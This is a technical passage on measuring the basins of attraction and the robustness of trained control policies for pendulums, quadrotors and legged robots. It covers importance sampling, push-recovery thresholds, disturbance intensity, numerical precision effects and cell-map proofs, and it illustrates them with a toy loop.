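Quasi-random sequences also spread the starts evenly, and they don't need cells. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) measures basins with 50,000 quasi-random starts for each of three simulated systems and reports that they fill 84.8, 95.0 and 56.2 percent of their test boxes. The binomial error formula does not apply to such points because they are not chosen independently. The researchers used a million independent starts for their separate test for unsafe states, which is sensible because the 3/N bound requires independence.

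### Sampling more where failures are likely

When failures are rare, most rollouts end in recovery and add little information. Importance sampling draws more starts from regions where failure is likely, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. If μ is the intended start distribution and q is the one used for sampling, each start s gets the weight w(s) = μ(s)/q(s). The average of w(s) over all runs, with recoveries counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under μ.

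If the toy loop's start is drawn uniformly between −1.001 and 1.001, it fails from about 0.1 percent of starts, all at the ends of the range, so 1,000 plain rollouts would produce about one failure. If half the starts are instead drawn from the whole range and half from the two end strips beyond ±0.99, about 4.6 percent of the runs fail, and each failure counts with a weight of 0.022. The estimate from 1,000 such runs has a relative error of 14 percent. Plain sampling would need about 48,000 runs to match that.

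The example works because we can use the formula for the basin to place the strips. For a trained network, the dangerous region has to be found first. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) find it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested starts and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They run new rollouts mostly where the predictions are uncertain, draw a simple shape around the predicted failures, and then sample from a mixture with a share α from that shape and 1 − α from the intended distribution.

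*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) notes that the method is valid only if the sampling distribution covers the entire failure region. If q gives no probability to some failures, the estimate comes out too low, and the error can't be detected from the data. The second part of the mixture, the intended distribution, guarantees full coverage and caps every weight at 1/(1 − α). Failures that the model missed can still distort the estimate, because they turn up rarely and have large weights. In the toy example, one unexpected failure in the middle of the range would have a weight of 2 and would add 0.2 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.1%.

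Weighted outcomes are no longer plain successes and failures, so binomial intervals do not apply to them. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z and V are the mean and variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. The guarantee is expensive for short tests. For the toy example with 1,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 1.9 percent, almost all of it from the last term. One failure in 1,000 plain runs would give an exact bound of 0.47 percent. Importance sampling improves the estimate long before it improves this guarantee.

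With more runs, the new bound can become tighter than the binomial bound. Dietrich and colleagues tested a car that must brake behind another one, using a set of starts that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared. When they simulated braking at only 3, about 0.85 percent of the starts led to a collision. The gap between their bound and the true rate shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the binomial bound shrank at about 1/√N. The fast rate can't last indefinitely, because the mixture always places some runs outside the failure region and the variance never reaches zero. The gain was small on a quadcopter with 12 state variables, where the model's failure region missed some of the failures. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38 percent and the binomial bound 1.43, against a true rate of about 1.37.

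If only the start state is drawn from an altered distribution, only the start state needs a weight. An experimenter who also makes gusts more likely during the run has to multiply together one weight per time step, as in the Go2 evaluation, and over a long run a few rollouts can dominate the average.

### What Xu and Tran's percentages measure

Xu and Tran also concentrated their starts in one part of the test region, but they did not weight them. Their experiment is the most direct measurement of a trained policy's basin described so far.

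Each policy was a network with two hidden layers of 36 and 10 ReLU units. Its inputs were the four state variables, and its output was a motor voltage between −10 and 10 volts. During training, the network sampled the voltage from a normal distribution; in the laboratory, it always applied the mean of that distribution. The first policy was trained in the linear model and the second in the detailed model of the rig.

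Xu and Tran mapped the basins by simulating each closed loop for 40 seconds. A run succeeded if the pole stayed within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of upright during the final second and the cart never went more than 0.2 metres from the centre of the track. They first drew 5,000 uniform starts from the whole test box. They judged this too few for so large a box, so they also sampled around the successful starts, in neighbourhoods of growing radius, to find how far the basin reaches, which brought the total to 80,979 starts. The first policy recovered from 26,583 of them in its own model (33 percent) and from 16,318 in the detailed model (20 percent). The second policy recovered from 46,178 in the detailed model (57 percent).

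The toy loop shows why these percentages don't measure the basin's share of the box. Its basin fills exactly 10 percent of a test region from −10 to 10. If we draw 100 uniform starts, about 10 recover. We then draw 90 more starts around each of those 10. If the new starts lie within 0.5 of the original, 87.5 percent of them recover, and the overall success rate is 80 percent. If they lie within 5, 20 percent recover, and the overall rate is 19 percent. The success rate mostly reflects the sampling radius, since the basin is the same in both cases.

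Two further uncertainties make the percentages harder to interpret. Xu and Tran describe the 80,979 starts as meeting the success criteria, yet they count most of them as failures for two of the three loops, so it is unclear whether they kept the starts from which every loop failed. They also don't specify which loops' successful starts served as centres for the sampling. If the centres came from all three loops, the loop with the largest basin supplied the most, and the sampling exaggerated its lead.

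Xu and Tran could have corrected the estimate by weighting the starts if they had recorded the probability density from which they drew each one. Reporting the first 5,000 starts separately would have been simpler. The standard error for those starts is at most 0.7 percentage points, regardless of the size of the box. If only a few of the 5,000 recovered, Xu and Tran were right to want more starts, since a share of 1 percent would have a relative standard error of 14 percent. But drawing all 80,979 starts uniformly would have reduced that error to 3.5 percent with the same number of rollouts.

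If both policies ran from the same starts, the second policy recovers in the detailed model from at least 46,178 − 16,318 = 29,860 starts where the first does not. In that case, the second basin extends well beyond the first and is probably larger, although the data do not establish by how much. The search also left what Xu and Tran call a "hole" near the origin, where they took few samples. They assumed that the policy recovers there because it recovers from the surrounding states. They are probably right, since the policy trained there, but they could have settled the question with a thousand more rollouts.

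The laboratory runs agree with the ranking. In each run the cart stood still near the centre of the track while someone slowly raised the pole. The first policy failed in three of five runs, although nobody disturbed it. It dropped the pole within 5 seconds in one, left the track after about 4 seconds in another, and drifted off after almost 30 seconds in a third. Xu and Tran report no falls with the second policy, even when they tapped the pole. Their sensitivity analysis suggests that friction on the cart, which the linear model leaves out, is a likely cause of the difference.

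However, five runs per policy is a very small sample. Five successes in five runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the policies were equally reliable, all three failures would fall on the first policy by chance about 8 percent of the time. All ten runs also began close to upright, so they provide evidence about how the policies behave near the target but very little about how far the basins extend.

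### Measuring outwards from the target

When a basin fills a tiny share of its test region, start states drawn uniformly from that region mostly miss it. Two families of methods instead begin inside the basin and work outwards.

Nested sampling estimates a tiny fraction as a product of moderate ones. *Monte Carlo Anti-Differentiation for Approximate Weighted Model Integration* (2020) describes a program that does this with concentric balls, a technique that Dyer, Frieze and Kannan introduced in 1991. The smallest ball lies inside the set, so its volume is known. For each ball and the next larger one, the program estimates the ratio between the volumes of the set inside them, then multiplies these ratios. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings. With 2,000 independent samples per doubling, or 40,000 altogether, the product has a relative error of about 10 percent. Direct sampling would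 need about 100 million samples for the same error.

The samples are hard to get because each stage needs points spread uniformly over the part of the set inside the current ball. The program finds them with a random walk that stays within the set. For a basin, every step of the walk requires at least one rollout, and successive points resemble each other, so the method needs well over 40,000 rollouts. The accuracy guarantee also covers only convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. In a basin made of two large regions joined by a narrow passage, the walk can stay on one side for the whole computation, making the estimated volume far too small.

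Ray methods shoot lines from the target in random directions and find the distance r at which recovery first fails along each one. The basin's volume is the volume of the unit ball times the average of r^d, where d is the number of dimensions. *An algorithm for estimating volumes and other integrals in n dimensions* (2020) proves that, for a given distribution of ray lengths, the number of rays needed grows at most linearly with the dimension. That number also depends heavily on how common the longest rays are. Suppose one direction in 1,000 reaches twice as far as the rest. In ten dimensions, each of those directions contributes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much volume as any other, so together they hold about half of the total. A test with 100 rays has a 90 percent chance of missing them all, which would make the estimate about half the true volume. In 20 dimensions, they hold 99.9 percent of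 the volume.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) met an extreme form of this problem in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, where they measured regions in the space of a network's weights, which can have millions of dimensions. The ray estimate is correct on average, but they found that it is almost always too small by millions of orders of magnitude. To reduce the error, they shoot more rays in directions where the region is likely to be long and weight the results accordingly. For an exact ellipsoid with known axes, this removes the error completely. Since the estimate is never negative and is correct on average, it exceeds twice the true volume at most half the time and a thousand times the true volume at most once in a thousand. So when two choices of directions give widely different estimates, the larger one is usually more accurate.

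Ray methods also assume that a ray never re-enters the basin after leaving it. This assumption fails for Flint's one-dimensional square-root program. To the left of the target at 1.414, the first start that fails is 0, but the start at −20 overshoots and lands back in the basin.

In many dimensions, measuring a basin by the distance to its edge can miss nearly all of its volume. An earlier study had used this distance to estimate the basins of the patterns that a ring of oscillators settles into, treating each basin as a cube. Zhang and Strogatz repeated the measurement with 1,000 random directions per pattern and found that the cubes together make up at most 10^−34 of the state space, although the basins fill essentially all of it. Almost all of each basin lies in long, thin tentacles, which a straight line from the pattern can leave and re-enter. *The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026)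 proves that the basins have this shape in a closely related ring of oscillators.

Not every system has tentacles. *Rare but stable* (2026) reports a simple check for them, increasing the random push until it is as large as the state space and seeing whether any runs still return. In its model of oscillators that also move through space, the return probability fell to zero beyond a certain distance, so the basins are compact. Zhang and Strogatz argue that tentacles should be common where a modest number of basins must together fill a bounded, high-dimensional space. A control loop whose failed runs diverge does not have to meet this condition, and none of these studies examined a trained controller. Continuing each ray past its first failure to the edge of the test region takes little extra computation and would show whether a particular policy's basin has tentacles.

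### When rounding errors decide the outcome

The discussion so far has assumed that each start has a definite outcome and that the simulation gets it right, but near a basin boundary a tiny numerical error can move a run into the wrong basin. If the boundary is smooth, the share of starts within a distance ε of it is proportional to ε and is negligible in double-precision arithmetic. If the boundary is fractal, with new detail at every scale, this share shrinks only as ε^α, with α below 1. At α = 0.2, making the simulation ten times as precise reduces the share by only 37 percent.

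*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* tests how numerical precision affects the estimates, using a damped pendulum under a periodic force. Four attractors dominate the system, and their basins interleave so finely that three of the regions they form share the same boundary. The researchers repeated the simulation, keeping only the first p digits of every number. The outcomes of several of the 50 fixed starts changed with p. But with 1,000 starts, most estimates of basin stability stayed within one standard error of the value computed at the highest precision. Presumably about as many runs cross the boundary one way as the other, so the changes mostly cancel out in the total.

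The total is also unreliable when basins are riddled, meaning that every neighbourhood of every point in a basin, however small, contains a positive share of starts that end up elsewhere. In tests on a simple map of the plane with three intermingled riddled basins, changing the precision shifted the estimates by up to 50 percent, with no trend that would allow a correction. Sampling only close to one attractor, where its own basin takes up nearly all the space, reduced most of the variation to about one standard error.

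One proposed check for rounding error works without knowing the shape of the basin. It is to estimate the basin stability twice, at high and low precision, for instance with 64-bit and then 32-bit numbers. If the two estimates differ by less than the standard error from sampling, rounding is not the main problem. Both estimates should use the same start states, because with different ones, sampling noise alone would make them differ by more than one standard error about half the time.

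The check covers rounding but not a badly chosen solver, which can distort the result more. Suryadevara and colleagues studied packed elastic discs that move downhill in energy until they jam. Earlier work had described the basins of this system as fractal, but many of those studies had used fast approximate methods to find where each start ends up. For packings of about 64 discs or more, two popular methods of this kind almost never found the right basin. When the team used an accurate solver and tightened its tolerance until the outcomes stopped changing, the basins turned out to be smooth. Tightening the solver's tolerance is therefore the first thing to try when a policy's basin appears to consist of many tiny, scattered pieces. The policy's own sampling period must stay fixed, because it is part of the closed loop and changing it would change the basin.

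Some trained policies amplify small differences. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that policies from two standard algorithms produced stable motion in simple tasks such as balancing a pole. In simulated walking and running, however, it reports that every learning method tested produced chaotic motion, in which nearby states separate exponentially. Chaotic motion is a good reason to run the precision check, but it does not by itself imply a fractal basin, since a robot could walk in a slightly different way from every start and never fall.

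*A test for fractal boundaries based on the basin entropy* (Puy, Daza and colleagues, 2021) describes a more specific test, which uses a map of the basin on a two-dimensional slice. The test places many small discs on the boundary and computes −Σ p ln p for each disc, where each p is the share of the disc that belongs to one basin. If the boundary looks straight at that scale, the average over all discs is 0.4395, and a value clearly above or below this indicates a fractal boundary. The paper uses 10,000 discs, each five grid steps in radius, on a map of a million starts. An average close to 0.4395 suggests a smooth boundary but does not prove one, because different mixtures of discs can produce the same average.

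## Perturbing the policy while it runs

A perturbation test disturbs the closed loop while it runs, whereas the tests described so far only set the start state. Perturbation tests measure three different properties, although papers on trained policies often group them under "robustness". A single push moves the state and then stops, so in a noise-free loop it only probes the same basin from another start state. A lasting disturbance, such as a steady wind, changes the equation of motion for the whole run. A changed mass, delay or motor creates a new closed loop with its own basin.

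A policy can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In the toy loop with control −sat(kx), every gain k above 1 gives the same basin, from −1 to 1. Raising the gain from 2 to 10 still changes what else the loop can tolerate:

| Limit of what the loop tolerates | Gain 2 | Gain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single push from rest | 1 | 1 |
| Constant push | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0.60 | 0.15 |

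### Choosing a push

After an instantaneous push, the rest of the run depends only on the state the push produces. An experimenter can therefore describe the push by that state. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) does this by reporting the size of its laboratory taps as an angle.

Real pushes take time, and the effect of a short one depends on its force multiplied by its duration. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated legged robot receives pushes of 50 to 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds. In *P-BFM* (2026), a simulated humanoid receives pushes of 50 to 200 newtons at the pelvis for 0.2 seconds. The humanoid's strongest push delivers more momentum than the legged robot's (40 newton-seconds against 30), even though its force is smaller.

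Each kind of push reaches only some of the states in the basin. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) makes this point about self-sustaining patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life, and it also holds for machines. A sharp blow to a cart and pole at rest changes their two velocities but not the cart's position or the pole's angle. Blows of every size and direction can therefore reach only a two-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional state space. To reach the other states, the experimenter has to push again during the recovery or set the positions directly in the simulator.

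For horizontal pushes, evenly spaced angles around the full circle are a sensible default. The timing of a push matters for a walking robot, because its posture changes throughout the stride, but not for a loop that has settled at a point. The legged-robot test draws the time of the push at random from a one-second window so that no posture is favoured. The humanoid test applies the same push directions to every method it compares and records separately whether tracking had already failed in the second before the push. It counts a run as recovered if the robot follows its commanded heading and horizontal velocity again within 3 or 5 seconds. *P-BFM* notes that the resulting rate doesn't measure recovery from falls in general, because the criterion doesn't require an upright posture.

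Pushes can also add up. If the toy loop, at gain 2, receives repeated pushes of 0.6 in the same direction, its state stays below 1 indefinitely as long as the pushes are more than 2 ln(1/(1 − 0.6)) = 1.83 time units apart. At shorter intervals, each push arrives before the loop has recovered enough from the last one, and the state eventually passes 1. Schultz and colleagues show the same effect in a driven pendulum that would recover from any one of the pushes but leaves its basin when they come every 0.1 time units.

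The independence time is the gap after which pushes no longer interact. If the state stays in the basin after a single push with probability β, and successive pushes are at least one independence time apart, the probability of surviving n pushes is at least (β − δ − ε)^n. Here δ accounts for slow returns and ε for the small displacement remaining from the previous push. Even when both are near zero, a policy that survives 99 percent of single pushes is only guaranteed a 37 percent chance of surviving 100.

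### Finding the recovery threshold

The recovery threshold in a given direction is the push size at which recovery turns into failure. Bisection starts with one size from which the policy recovers and one at which it fails, tests the size halfway between them, and repeats on the half whose ends have different outcomes. In the toy loop, with starting sizes of 0 and 2, ten rollouts narrow the threshold to an interval 0.002 wide, while a sweep in equal steps would need about a thousand.

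Stopping runs too early lowers the measured threshold, just as it shrinks the measured basin. At a horizon of 5, bisection in the toy loop converges to 0.83 instead of 1. *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability* (2014), a study of the smallest disturbance that makes a smooth fluid flow turbulent, reports that too short a horizon makes the jump that marks the threshold less sharp. If the outcome of a midpoint run is still unclear, the experimenter should extend the run before continuing the bisection.

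Bisection also assumes that recovery is monotonic, meaning that the policy fails to recover from every push above the threshold. This assumption can be false for a pole that can swing all the way round. Suppose a policy can catch the pole if it passes upright at a speed of at most 1, and does nothing once the pole has fallen. Suppose also that friction removes a fixed amount of energy per turn, equal to the pole's kinetic energy at speed 2. If a push gives the pole a speed between 1 and 2, the policy fails, because the pole falls and can't climb back to the top. If the push gives it a speed of 2.1, the policy recovers, because the pole goes round once and arrives at the top with a speed of 0.64. Above √5, or about 2.24, the pole arrives too fast and falls again.

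Bisection between 0 and 4.2 would converge to 2.24 in this example, although a push just above 1 already fails. It is safer to run a coarse sweep first and then bisect the lowest interval where recovery turns into failure. The sweep can still miss a band of failures narrower than its step. Morr and colleagues define two numbers that reveal the problem. The minimal critical shock is the distance from the attractor to the nearest state that fails to return, and the maximal non-critical shock is the distance to the farthest state that does return. For pushes of up to 3.2 in the pole example, they are 1 and 3.

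A good plot shows the share of runs that recovered against push size, with a binomial interval at each size and a mark at the largest push used in training. If recovery is monotonic in every direction, the height of the curve at a given size is the share of directions whose threshold exceeds that size, so ten bisection steps in each of 50 directions (500 rollouts in total) give the whole curve. A polar plot of the thresholds also helps, because an average over directions can hide a weak side. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* draws one by fitting a boundary between the recovered and failed pushes.

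If the claim is about a training method, the error bars should reflect the differences between trained networks. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) does this in its pendulum experiments, which vary the probability that the motor acts in reverse. It tests ten training runs of each method for 100 episodes each and computes the intervals from the ten run averages. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would have ignored the variation between training runs.

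### A push sweep on a flying robot

In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025) tested a trained policy for a 5.5-kilogram quadrotor that folds its rotors into wheels as it lands. In simulation, they applied 64 horizontal pushes, varying the direction over a quarter circle and the force from 0.6 to 8 times the full thrust of one rotor. The strongest push was twice the full thrust of all four rotors. For each push, they ran the control loop for 5 seconds and recorded the speed at impact and the final distance from the goal.

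The policy landed gently and close to the goal until the force reached a threshold between 5 and 6 rotor thrusts, and failed above that. This threshold was at least 25 times the largest force in training, 0.2 rotor thrusts. A conventional controller, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the robot, recovered from some larger pushes but often hit the ground too fast even after smaller ones.

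This is good evidence that a policy can recover from pushes far beyond those it trained on. The threshold is less certain because the tested forces were almost one rotor thrust apart. Seven bisection steps per direction would have narrowed that gap to less than 0.01 rotor thrusts. Mandralis and colleagues tested only a quarter circle because the robot is symmetric, but the trained network may not be, so the other three quarters could have lower thresholds.

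They then repeated the sweep with the thrust of the four rotors multiplied by 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 1.1. The learned policy still recovered from considerable pushes, but over a much smaller range, and the conventional controller failed in almost every test. Changing the thrust changes the closed loop, so the second sweep measures a different basin and the two thresholds belong on separate curves.

### The smallest push that defeats recovery

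The lowest threshold over all directions is the size of the smallest push that can make the policy fail. It is a worst-case measure, whereas basin volume is an average. The biased copy of the toy loop, which settles at −0.1, has the same basin as the original, and therefore the same volume, but a push of 0.9 to the left is enough to take it to the edge, which is 10 percent less than the original needs.

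In many dimensions the two measures can differ much more. A narrow failure region that reaches almost to the target takes up hardly any volume, and random pushes rarely point into it. In 12 dimensions, only about one random direction in 15,000 lies within 30 degrees of a given direction, compared with one in six in the plane.

The search therefore has to be guided. The method in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) first finds any point on the edge of the basin, then moves along the edge in steps that bring it closer to the attractor. This search can stop at a local minimum of the distance, so it is worth repeating from several places on the edge. *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability* instead fixes the size of the disturbance, searches for the disturbance of that size that leaves the system farthest from its resting state, and increases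 the size until a run escapes. It also finds that the smallest disturbance that causes escape is unrelated to the direction in which tiny deviations grow most, so the linearized loop is a poor guide to which direction to push.

Any push that makes the policy fail gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest such push, but a search that finds no smaller one does not establish a lower bound, however long it runs. Changing the units of one state variable can also change which push counts as smallest.

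### Disturbances that last

Add a constant push of 0.2 to the toy loop with gain 2:

dx/dt = x − sat(2x) + 0.2.

Near zero this becomes dx/dt = −x + 0.2, so the loop settles at 0.2. Above 1/2 the equation is dx/dt = x − 0.8, which puts the upper edge of the basin at 0.8, and the same calculation on the other side puts the lower edge at −1.2. The basin is still 2 units wide, so it still fills half of the test region if settling at 0.2 counts as recovery. But the distance from the resting point to the nearer edge has fallen from 1 to 0.6.

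With a constant push d, the distance from the resting point to the edge of the basin is 1 − 2d. At d = 0.5 the resting point meets the edge, and for larger pushes there is no resting point. The basin's share of the test region stays at 50 percent for every push below 0.5 and then drops to zero, so someone who tracked only the volume would have no warning.

The gain k determines where this happens. Without a push, a state x between 0 and 1 moves back towards zero at speed (k − 1)x up to x = 1/k, and at speed 1 − x beyond it. This restoring speed peaks at 1 − 1/k, when x = 1/k. A constant push weaker than this peak moves the state only to the point where the restoring speed equals the push. A stronger push carries the state past x = 1/k and out of the basin. The limit on the push is 0.5 at gain 2 and 0.9 at gain 10.

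Meyer and McGehee (2022), in *Intensity*, generalize this limit to any number of dimensions. They add a push g(t) to the rate of change, let it vary freely up to size r, and consider all the states the system can reach from the attractor under such pushes. The intensity of attraction is the largest r (strictly, the supremum) for which these states stay within a closed and bounded part of the basin. In one dimension, it is the peak restoring speed on the weaker side. In one of their examples, two population models have attractors with intensities of 0.25 and 0.318. Basin size and the local stability test can't detect this difference, because the attractors have the same basin and the models' equations have the same slopes at both resting points.

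A push of limited duration connects intensity with basin size. Write μ for the intensity 1 − 1/k. Solving the toy loop from rest shows that it recovers from a push of strength F and duration D if

F < μ / (1 − e^(−μD)).

| Duration of push | Largest strength, gain 2 | Largest strength, gain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.90 |

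For short pushes, strength times duration is close to 1 at both gains, and 1 is the distance to the edge of the basin. Long pushes measure the intensity instead. Sweeping the duration from well below the loop's recovery time to well above it measures both.

An alternating push can move a system further than a constant push of the same size. One example is the pole near upright from the earlier stability test, with k = 2 and weak damping (c = 0.2). In the linear model, a constant push of size d shifts the pole by d, but a push of the same size that alternates at close to the pole's own swinging frequency makes it swing by about 5d. A sweep of lasting disturbances should therefore vary the frequency as well as the size. The definition of intensity covers alternating pushes, but it also allows pushes that no gust could produce, such as one that changes a position without acting through the velocity.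 For a machine, it makes sense to restrict g(t) to forces and torques that can occur.

Intensity describes a loop that starts at its attractor. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also considers other starts. Its robust region of attraction contains the starts that converge under every permitted disturbance. The paper assumes that the disturbance vanishes at the target. A constant wind does not, so for the toy loop we have to weaken the requirement from converging to staying near zero. If the push can vary anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, the starts that meet this weaker requirement run from −0.8 to 0.8, which is 40 percent of the test region, compared with 50 percent for the undisturbed basin.

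### Changing the machine

If the mass, delay or motor strength changes, the experimenter has to measure the basin again. Suppose the toy state grows at rate a instead of 1, so that dx/dt = ax − sat(2x). For a between 0 and 2, the edge of the basin is at 1/a. With 30 percent faster growth, the basin shrinks from 50 to 38 percent of the test region, and with 30 percent slower growth it expands to 71 percent. The share falls toward 25 percent as a approaches 2, and above 2 the basin is only the point x = 0.

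Meyer and McGehee also prove that an attractor survives, possibly in a slightly different place, if the new rate of change differs from the old one by less than the attractor's intensity at every state. For states between −1 and 1, changing the growth rate to a alters the rate of change by less than |a − 1|, so the theorem guarantees an attractor for the toy loop up to a = 1.5. The true limit is 2, and the theorem's bound is often lower than the true limit.

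Intensity gives no such guarantee against delay. If each command takes effect τ time units late, the toy loop returns to zero only if

τ < arccos(1/k) / √(k² − 1),

which is 0.60 at gain 2 and 0.15 at gain 10. The higher gain withstands a stronger wind but tolerates only a quarter of the delay. Shorter delays still shrink the basin. After a push to p, the state grows to p·e^τ before the first correction arrives, so a delay of 0.1 lowers the largest recoverable push from 1 to about 0.9 at either gain.

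Researchers usually train a policy on the nominal system and change one thing at a time during testing. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) does this with the pole length and motor force of a cart-pole. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger sweep from a competition in which four trained policies had to swing up and balance a double pendulum, two linked rods with a motor driving one of the joints. The organizers varied the model parameters, velocity noise, torque noise, motor lag and measurement delay in 21 steps each, and added 50 random sequences of torque disturbances. The robustness score is the average success rate over these six categories. With the motor at the elbow, the four policies scored 0.75, 0.73, 0.69 and 0.24.

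A success rate from such a sweep depends on the range of severities tested. *Velocity-History-Based Soft Actor-Critic Tackling IROS'24 Competition "AI Olympics with RealAIGym"* (2024) reports that one entry, with the motor at the shoulder, succeeded at every level of torque noise but at 17 of the 21 delays (81 percent). If longer delays are always harder, the entry's failure threshold lies between the 17th and 18th delays, and doubling the range would have roughly halved the percentage. The threshold in milliseconds would be easier to compare across studies.

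Every run in the competition also begins with the pendulum hanging down. The score therefore measures how far the machine can change before the policy fails from that one starting position, not how much of the basin remains. It doesn't cover effects missing from the simulator either. The policy that scored 0.24 was very robust to unknown disturbances on the real pendulum, after its team trained it on recordings from that machine.

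In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested policies that choose both an action and how long to hold it. They used a pendulum, a cart-pole and two quadrotor models, changing the mass by up to 30 percent either way and, in separate tests, applying constant, periodic and impulse disturbances. Every disturbed run finished safely. However, a safety layer predicts the next state and hands control to a conventional backup controller if the prediction crosses a limit, so this result reflects the policy and its backup together.

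The share of steps on which the backup took over is more informative about the policy. When the cart-pole was 30 percent lighter, the backup took over on 13.9 percent of steps, but extra mass did not cause this problem. A lighter system responds faster than the one the controller was designed for, so a sweep that only adds mass can miss the harder direction. On the 12-variable quadrotor, the backup never intervened under either mass change, or under thrust disturbances that included impulses of up to 2 newtons. The mass result is fairly strong evidence about the policy itself, but the thrust result is weaker because these disturbances mainly affect altitude and the backup responds to tilt.

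### Basins under random noise

Random noise that acts throughout the run has the same effect as a policy that samples its actions, so a map of return probabilities replaces the sharp-edged basin. For the toy loop at gain 2, let noise of strength σ act on the state, so that on its own it would move the state by a typical distance of σ√t in time t. Count a run as returned if it comes within 0.5 of zero before it passes 2. For small σ and starts near the upper edge, the probability of return is approximately

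q(x) = Φ((1 − x)√2/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 0.1, a start at 0.9 returns 92 percent of the time, a start at 1 half the time, and a start at 1.1 still returns 8 percent of the time. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* builds on functions of this kind, called committors, which give the probability of reaching one set before another.

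Estimating the probability for a single start takes many rollouts, but estimating the average over a distribution of starts needs only one rollout per start. The same paper suggests drawing a start, running the loop for a time drawn from a stated distribution, and recording whether the state is in the target set at that moment. Each rollout gives a yes or no, so the binomial error formula applies as it does without noise.

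A higher gain makes escape under noise much rarer. With σ = 0.3 and a start at zero, the toy loop takes on average about 800 time units to pass 2 or −2 at gain 2, and about 25,000 at gain 10. The chance of escape within 100 time units is roughly 12 percent at gain 2 and 0.4 percent at gain 10, although the noise-free basins are identical.

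## Bounding the basin with cell maps and reachable sets

Testing random start states gives an estimate of the basin's size but proves nothing about the states between them. Cell maps and reachable sets follow whole regions of start states at once, so they can prove that every state in a region recovers. The region proven to recover is usually smaller than the true basin, and the computation needed for the proof grows quickly with the number of state variables.

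### Replacing long runs with many short ones

A cell map divides the test region into cells, runs the control loop briefly from each one, and chains the results to cover longer times. For example, if every state in region A is in region B one second later, and every state in B is in region C one second after that, then every state in A is in C after two seconds. This can be concluded without simulating a two-second run.

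Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, apply the idea to robot controllers, including trained ones, in four steps:

1. Divide the state space into a grid of equal cells and run the closed loop for a short time τ from every corner.
2. Around the end point of each corner run, draw a ball of radius Ld/2. Add an arrow from the cell to every cell that one of its balls touches. Here d is the cell's diagonal, and L is a Lipschitz constant, a number such that two runs starting a distance r apart end at most Lr apart.
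3. Group the cells that can reach each other along arrows. A group with at least one arrow inside it is a recurrent set, where the loop might stay. The recurrent sets and the paths between them form the Morse graph.
4. For every cell, list the recurrent sets it can reach. If there is only one, and no other recurrent set can be reached from it, every state in the cell ends up there.

The balls make the result a proof. Every point in a cell lies within d/2 of some corner, so its run ends within Ld/2 of where that corner's run ends. The arrows therefore include every move that a trajectory makes, though they may also include moves that none makes. These extra arrows can cause the computed basin to omit part of the true basin, but they can't add points outside it.

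The paper illustrates this with eight regions, numbered 0 to 7. Regions 1 and 2 can reach each other, and so can 5 and 6, which gives two attractors. Regions 0 and 3 lead only to the first attractor, and region 7 leads only to the second. The guaranteed basins are therefore {0, 1, 2, 3} and {5, 6, 7}. Region 4 belongs to neither because it has paths to both attractors. Its states may split between the two or all go to the same one, and finding out which would require smaller cells.

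The guarantee depends on L, which Vieira and colleagues acknowledge can only be estimated in practice. If the estimate is too low, the map can miss an arrow and wrongly place a failing cell in the basin.

### Sixteen cells on the toy loop

The toy loop's usual test region extends from −2 to 2. With cells 0.25 wide and runs of length τ = 1, the map needs 17 corner runs. Nearby states separate at a rate of at most 1, so L = e^τ = 2.72 and the balls have radius 0.34.

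The corners of the cell from 0.5 to 0.75 end at 0.18 and 0.37. With the balls added, every state in the cell ends between −0.16 and 0.71, which is below 0.75. The same calculation for the other cells between −0.75 and 0.75 shows that no arrow leaves this block. In the cell from 0.75 to 1, the lower corner ends at 0.37 and the upper corner stays at 1. Its arrows lead both into the block and past 1, so the map can't guarantee recovery from any part of the cell, although every state in it below 1 does recover. The guaranteed basin therefore runs from −0.75 to 0.75 and fills 37.5 percent of the test region, while the true basin fills 50 percent.

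The map also gives an upper bound on the basin. No arrow from a cell beyond 1.25 leads back towards zero, which proves that states in another 37.5 percent of the test region never recover. The four cells next to the two edges, or 25 percent of the region, remain undecided.

| Cell width | Cells | Proved to recover | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 0.125 | 32 | 43.8% | 12.5% |
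| 0.0625 | 64 | 46.9% | 6.3% |

Halving the cell width halves the undecided share, but it multiplies the number of cells by 2 in one dimension and by 4,096 in twelve.

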